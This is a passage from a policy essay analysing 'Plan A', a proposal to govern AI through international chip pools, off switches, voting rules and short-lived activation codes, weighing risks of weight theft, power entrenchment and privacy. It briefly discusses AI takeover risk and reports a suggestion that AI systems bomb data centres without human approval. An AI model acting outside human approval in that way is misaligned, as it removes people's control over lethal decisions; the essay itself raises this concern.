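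Remote use also makes abuse harder to detect from outside. Inspectors can confirm that all million chips in a Brazilian data centre are in place without learning who is using them. They also need to know what the chips are computing. This raises privacy concerns that nuclear fuel accounting does not, because a regulator can account for every gram of uranium in a reactor without knowing what anybody does with the electricity.

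A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anybody who copies the file can run the model on other chips. If the body discovers the diverted training run on day 91 and switches off the site, it recovers the chips but not any copies already made. It also can't recover a model whose weights a company has published. A veto is useful before training, and often before release, but may have very little effect afterwards.

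Someone who stole a frontier model would still need chips to run it. Exclusivity would help, since nobody outside the pool could lawfully own enough. But Plan A predicts that governments would miss 1.5 per cent of chips, which would be 150,000 in a stock of 10 million, and a stolen model would give a project using them a large head start.

Plan A would also make copying harder. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres where guards search visitors for USB drives and network connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Making a 10-terabyte file take 20 years to transfer would require a limit of about 127 kilobits a second, little more than twice the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. A site serving millions of customers would need far more bandwidth, so somebody would have to check what was in the traffic.

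In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought doubts that a switch would act in time. The "tinder" is the stock of chips that Plan A would let accumulate. By the plan's estimates, that stock would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and could shorten an uncontrolled burst of AI improving AI from a year to two weeks. If inspectors needed several days to confirm a violation, the violator could have copied its weights and research elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centre.

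Forethought also questions whether the country with the veto would use it. Plan A's projected split of compute in 2040 is 35 per cent for the United States, 20 per cent for China and 45 per cent for everyone else. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach, with 80 per cent of these held by the United States, 8 per cent by China and 12 per cent by everyone else. If China responded to an American violation by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would do better to keep its chips and join the race, unless it was very frightened of the AI itself. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would give the most dangerous veto to a machine.

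### Would a compute regime entrench whoever runs it?

Some of the people who developed the case for governing AI through chips have also warned of its dangers. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, says that intrusive measures risk "propping up the powerful, and entrenching authoritarian regimes". Companies might capture the regulator, and officials would have more opportunities for corruption. Sastry and colleagues, an overlapping group, add that centralised power has historically made it easier to suppress dissent.

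Scott Alexander thinks critics of Plan A have exaggerated the danger. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he compares the plan's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. He argues that this system is annoying but has not produced a dictatorship, and that chip factories should be easier to regulate because they are fewer and belong to bigger companies. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and a chip expert he consulted gave a range from the 20th to the 95th.

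He also points out that the Trump administration enacted much of this in January 2026 with little protest. Its rules required chipmakers to check the identity of their customers' customers, certify that those customers kept the chips physically secure, and send chips to outside laboratories for testing.

The comparison with medicines is convincing on registration, inspection and security. It is much weaker on the off switch, which Alexander lists among the rules but hardly discusses. An inspector who abuses the medicine rules can close a factory or harass a pharmacist, but a government with the off switch could stop AI systems that a whole economy had come to depend on.

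Privacy is a separate worry. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments equipment for reading data as it passes through AI data centres. If people use AI for business, engineering and politics, that equipment could expose almost everything they do. Alexander replies that companies already monitor conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada. But the US government normally has to get such records from a company through a legal process the company can contest. An official with direct access to the hardware could skip that process.

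Plan A compares its proposal with what would happen if nobody acted. It expects an uncontrolled race to end with one company, or the government that absorbs it, far ahead of everyone else. With published methods and a shared ceiling, it predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that every plan of this kind has a nearly identical alternative in which the people in charge keep the controls and drop the sharing, and that those people would always do better by choosing the alternative. A Plan A author replied that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies, is "way less bad than a single global dictator", but conceded that advanced AI tends to concentrate power and that resisting this would be very hard. *Is it Actually a Deal?* had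 already raised a similar objection about privacy, that the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop countries from leaving the deal but none to make them respect private conversations. Alexander partly agrees, since he thinks a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without requiring companies to publish their methods.

The commenter's "always" goes too far. If the United States and China stopped sharing compute with other countries, Taiwan and the Netherlands could hold back chips and chipmaking machines, at least until the two powers could make their own. Dropping privacy would be easier, because neither government would lose anything to the other. The objection is therefore strongest where the people who benefit from a promise cannot enforce it, and Plan A gives most countries no clear vote. The author also replies that governments could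 corrupt any rival plan in the same way, which is true but does not fix the problem in Plan A.

Forethought worries that sharing under Plan A would bring China close to the American level in both chips and methods, making a Chinese victory more likely if the deal collapsed. It expects such a victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, but it thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

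Foreign policy experts are divided on whether a treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* reports a 2026 survey of 362 people, in which 43 per cent expected a binding international treaty to have that effect. More than 60 per cent expected the same of a government takeover of a frontier AI company or of a serious accident. The survey measured concentration by how many actors could build frontier models, which is weak evidence of whether they would abuse that ability. Respondents were also asked about treaties in general, and 84 per cent of those who gave their location were in North America.

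Registering chips and inspecting factories would probably concentrate little power by themselves. Allocating compute, controlling an off switch and banning outside chips could concentrate a great deal. Plan A has versions of all three but spreads them between two rivals, which is safer than giving them to one body as long as the two remain rivals.

### Safeguards and the delay they cause

Fixed shares would give each of the ten countries a million chips by right. Six countries could no longer vote themselves the other four countries' chips, and no country would have to wait for a committee's permission. Large projects would take longer, however. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a frontier run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, which would take 58 days on the whole pool but 579 days on one member's share. Members could lend each other chips, but they would have to negotiate the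 loans. Fixed shares also would not stop a country from misusing its own chips, so the pool would still need a limit on training.

Requiring a supermajority of eight votes would make capture harder, but it would let any three countries block a decision. If each member independently refused one request in ten, 93 per cent of requests would pass, compared with almost all of them under a simple majority. That is a small reduction for routine decisions. For emergency stops, the same rule would be dangerous because three countries could block the suspension of a reckless training run. The founders could require eight votes to start an exceptionally large run and only four to suspend one for two weeks.

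Suspensions are expensive too. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, a million chips cost $31 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle for 60 days wastes about $1 billion of their value. The owner could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work during the suspension.

Expiry dates limit how long anybody can keep a power without fresh consent. They have to be short to prevent misuse. A million chips can match a frontier training run in 29 days, so a 30-day emergency order would be too long. If chips needed a new code every week, a diverted tenth of the pool could perform only 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations before it stopped, about a quarter of what it took to train GPT-6 Astra. The whole pool could perform ten times as many. Daily codes would cut both figures by a factor of seven, but they would also give a software fault or a hostile official seven times as many chances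 to stop legitimate work.

The body's own authority could also expire, perhaps every five years. That would give members a way out if the body became abusive, but it would also let a few countries threaten to end the arrangement at each renewal. The rule for what happens when members fail to agree on renewal would therefore matter a great deal. When the coffee quotas lapsed, exporters could sell as much as they liked, and a lapse here could restart the race with more chips than before.

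Courts can stop a body from exceeding its mandate, and Heim and colleagues recommend judicial review along with internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports. Ordinary litigation is too slow for compute. The German utility that challenged Euratom's limits on Russian uranium waited five years for a final judgment. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would multiply it by about 3,000 in five years. Judges would need the power to freeze a disputed use within a day or two and decide the case later. A freeze might delay an applicant with a good case by two weeks, but if a model were copied before the judge acted, a court order could not undo the copying.

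**Split custody** of the chips among ten countries limits how much any one host can seize, but it also increases the number of hosts that might try. Split custody gets harder when more than two powers have to restrain one another. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then stop only part of a European project and would have to trust China to stop the rest.

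Another form requires several parties to approve a large run with digital signatures before the chips will start. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to open. They note that it could make reckless action harder or give enormous power to each party able to refuse. The signatories would also need to know enough about the run to judge it, so developers would have to reveal trade secrets or wait for better ways to prove facts about a run without disclosing its details.

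Separating allocation from control of the off switch would protect most against capture. If the ten countries voted on shares while a separate panel of judges and engineers controlled the switch, six countries could still vote themselves all the compute, but they could not shut down the four that refused to go along. The panel could stop chips but could not assign them to anyone. The separation would also slow the response to a real emergency, because the countries would first have to convince the panel, and a run using the whole pool would pass 10²⁷ operations in less than three days.
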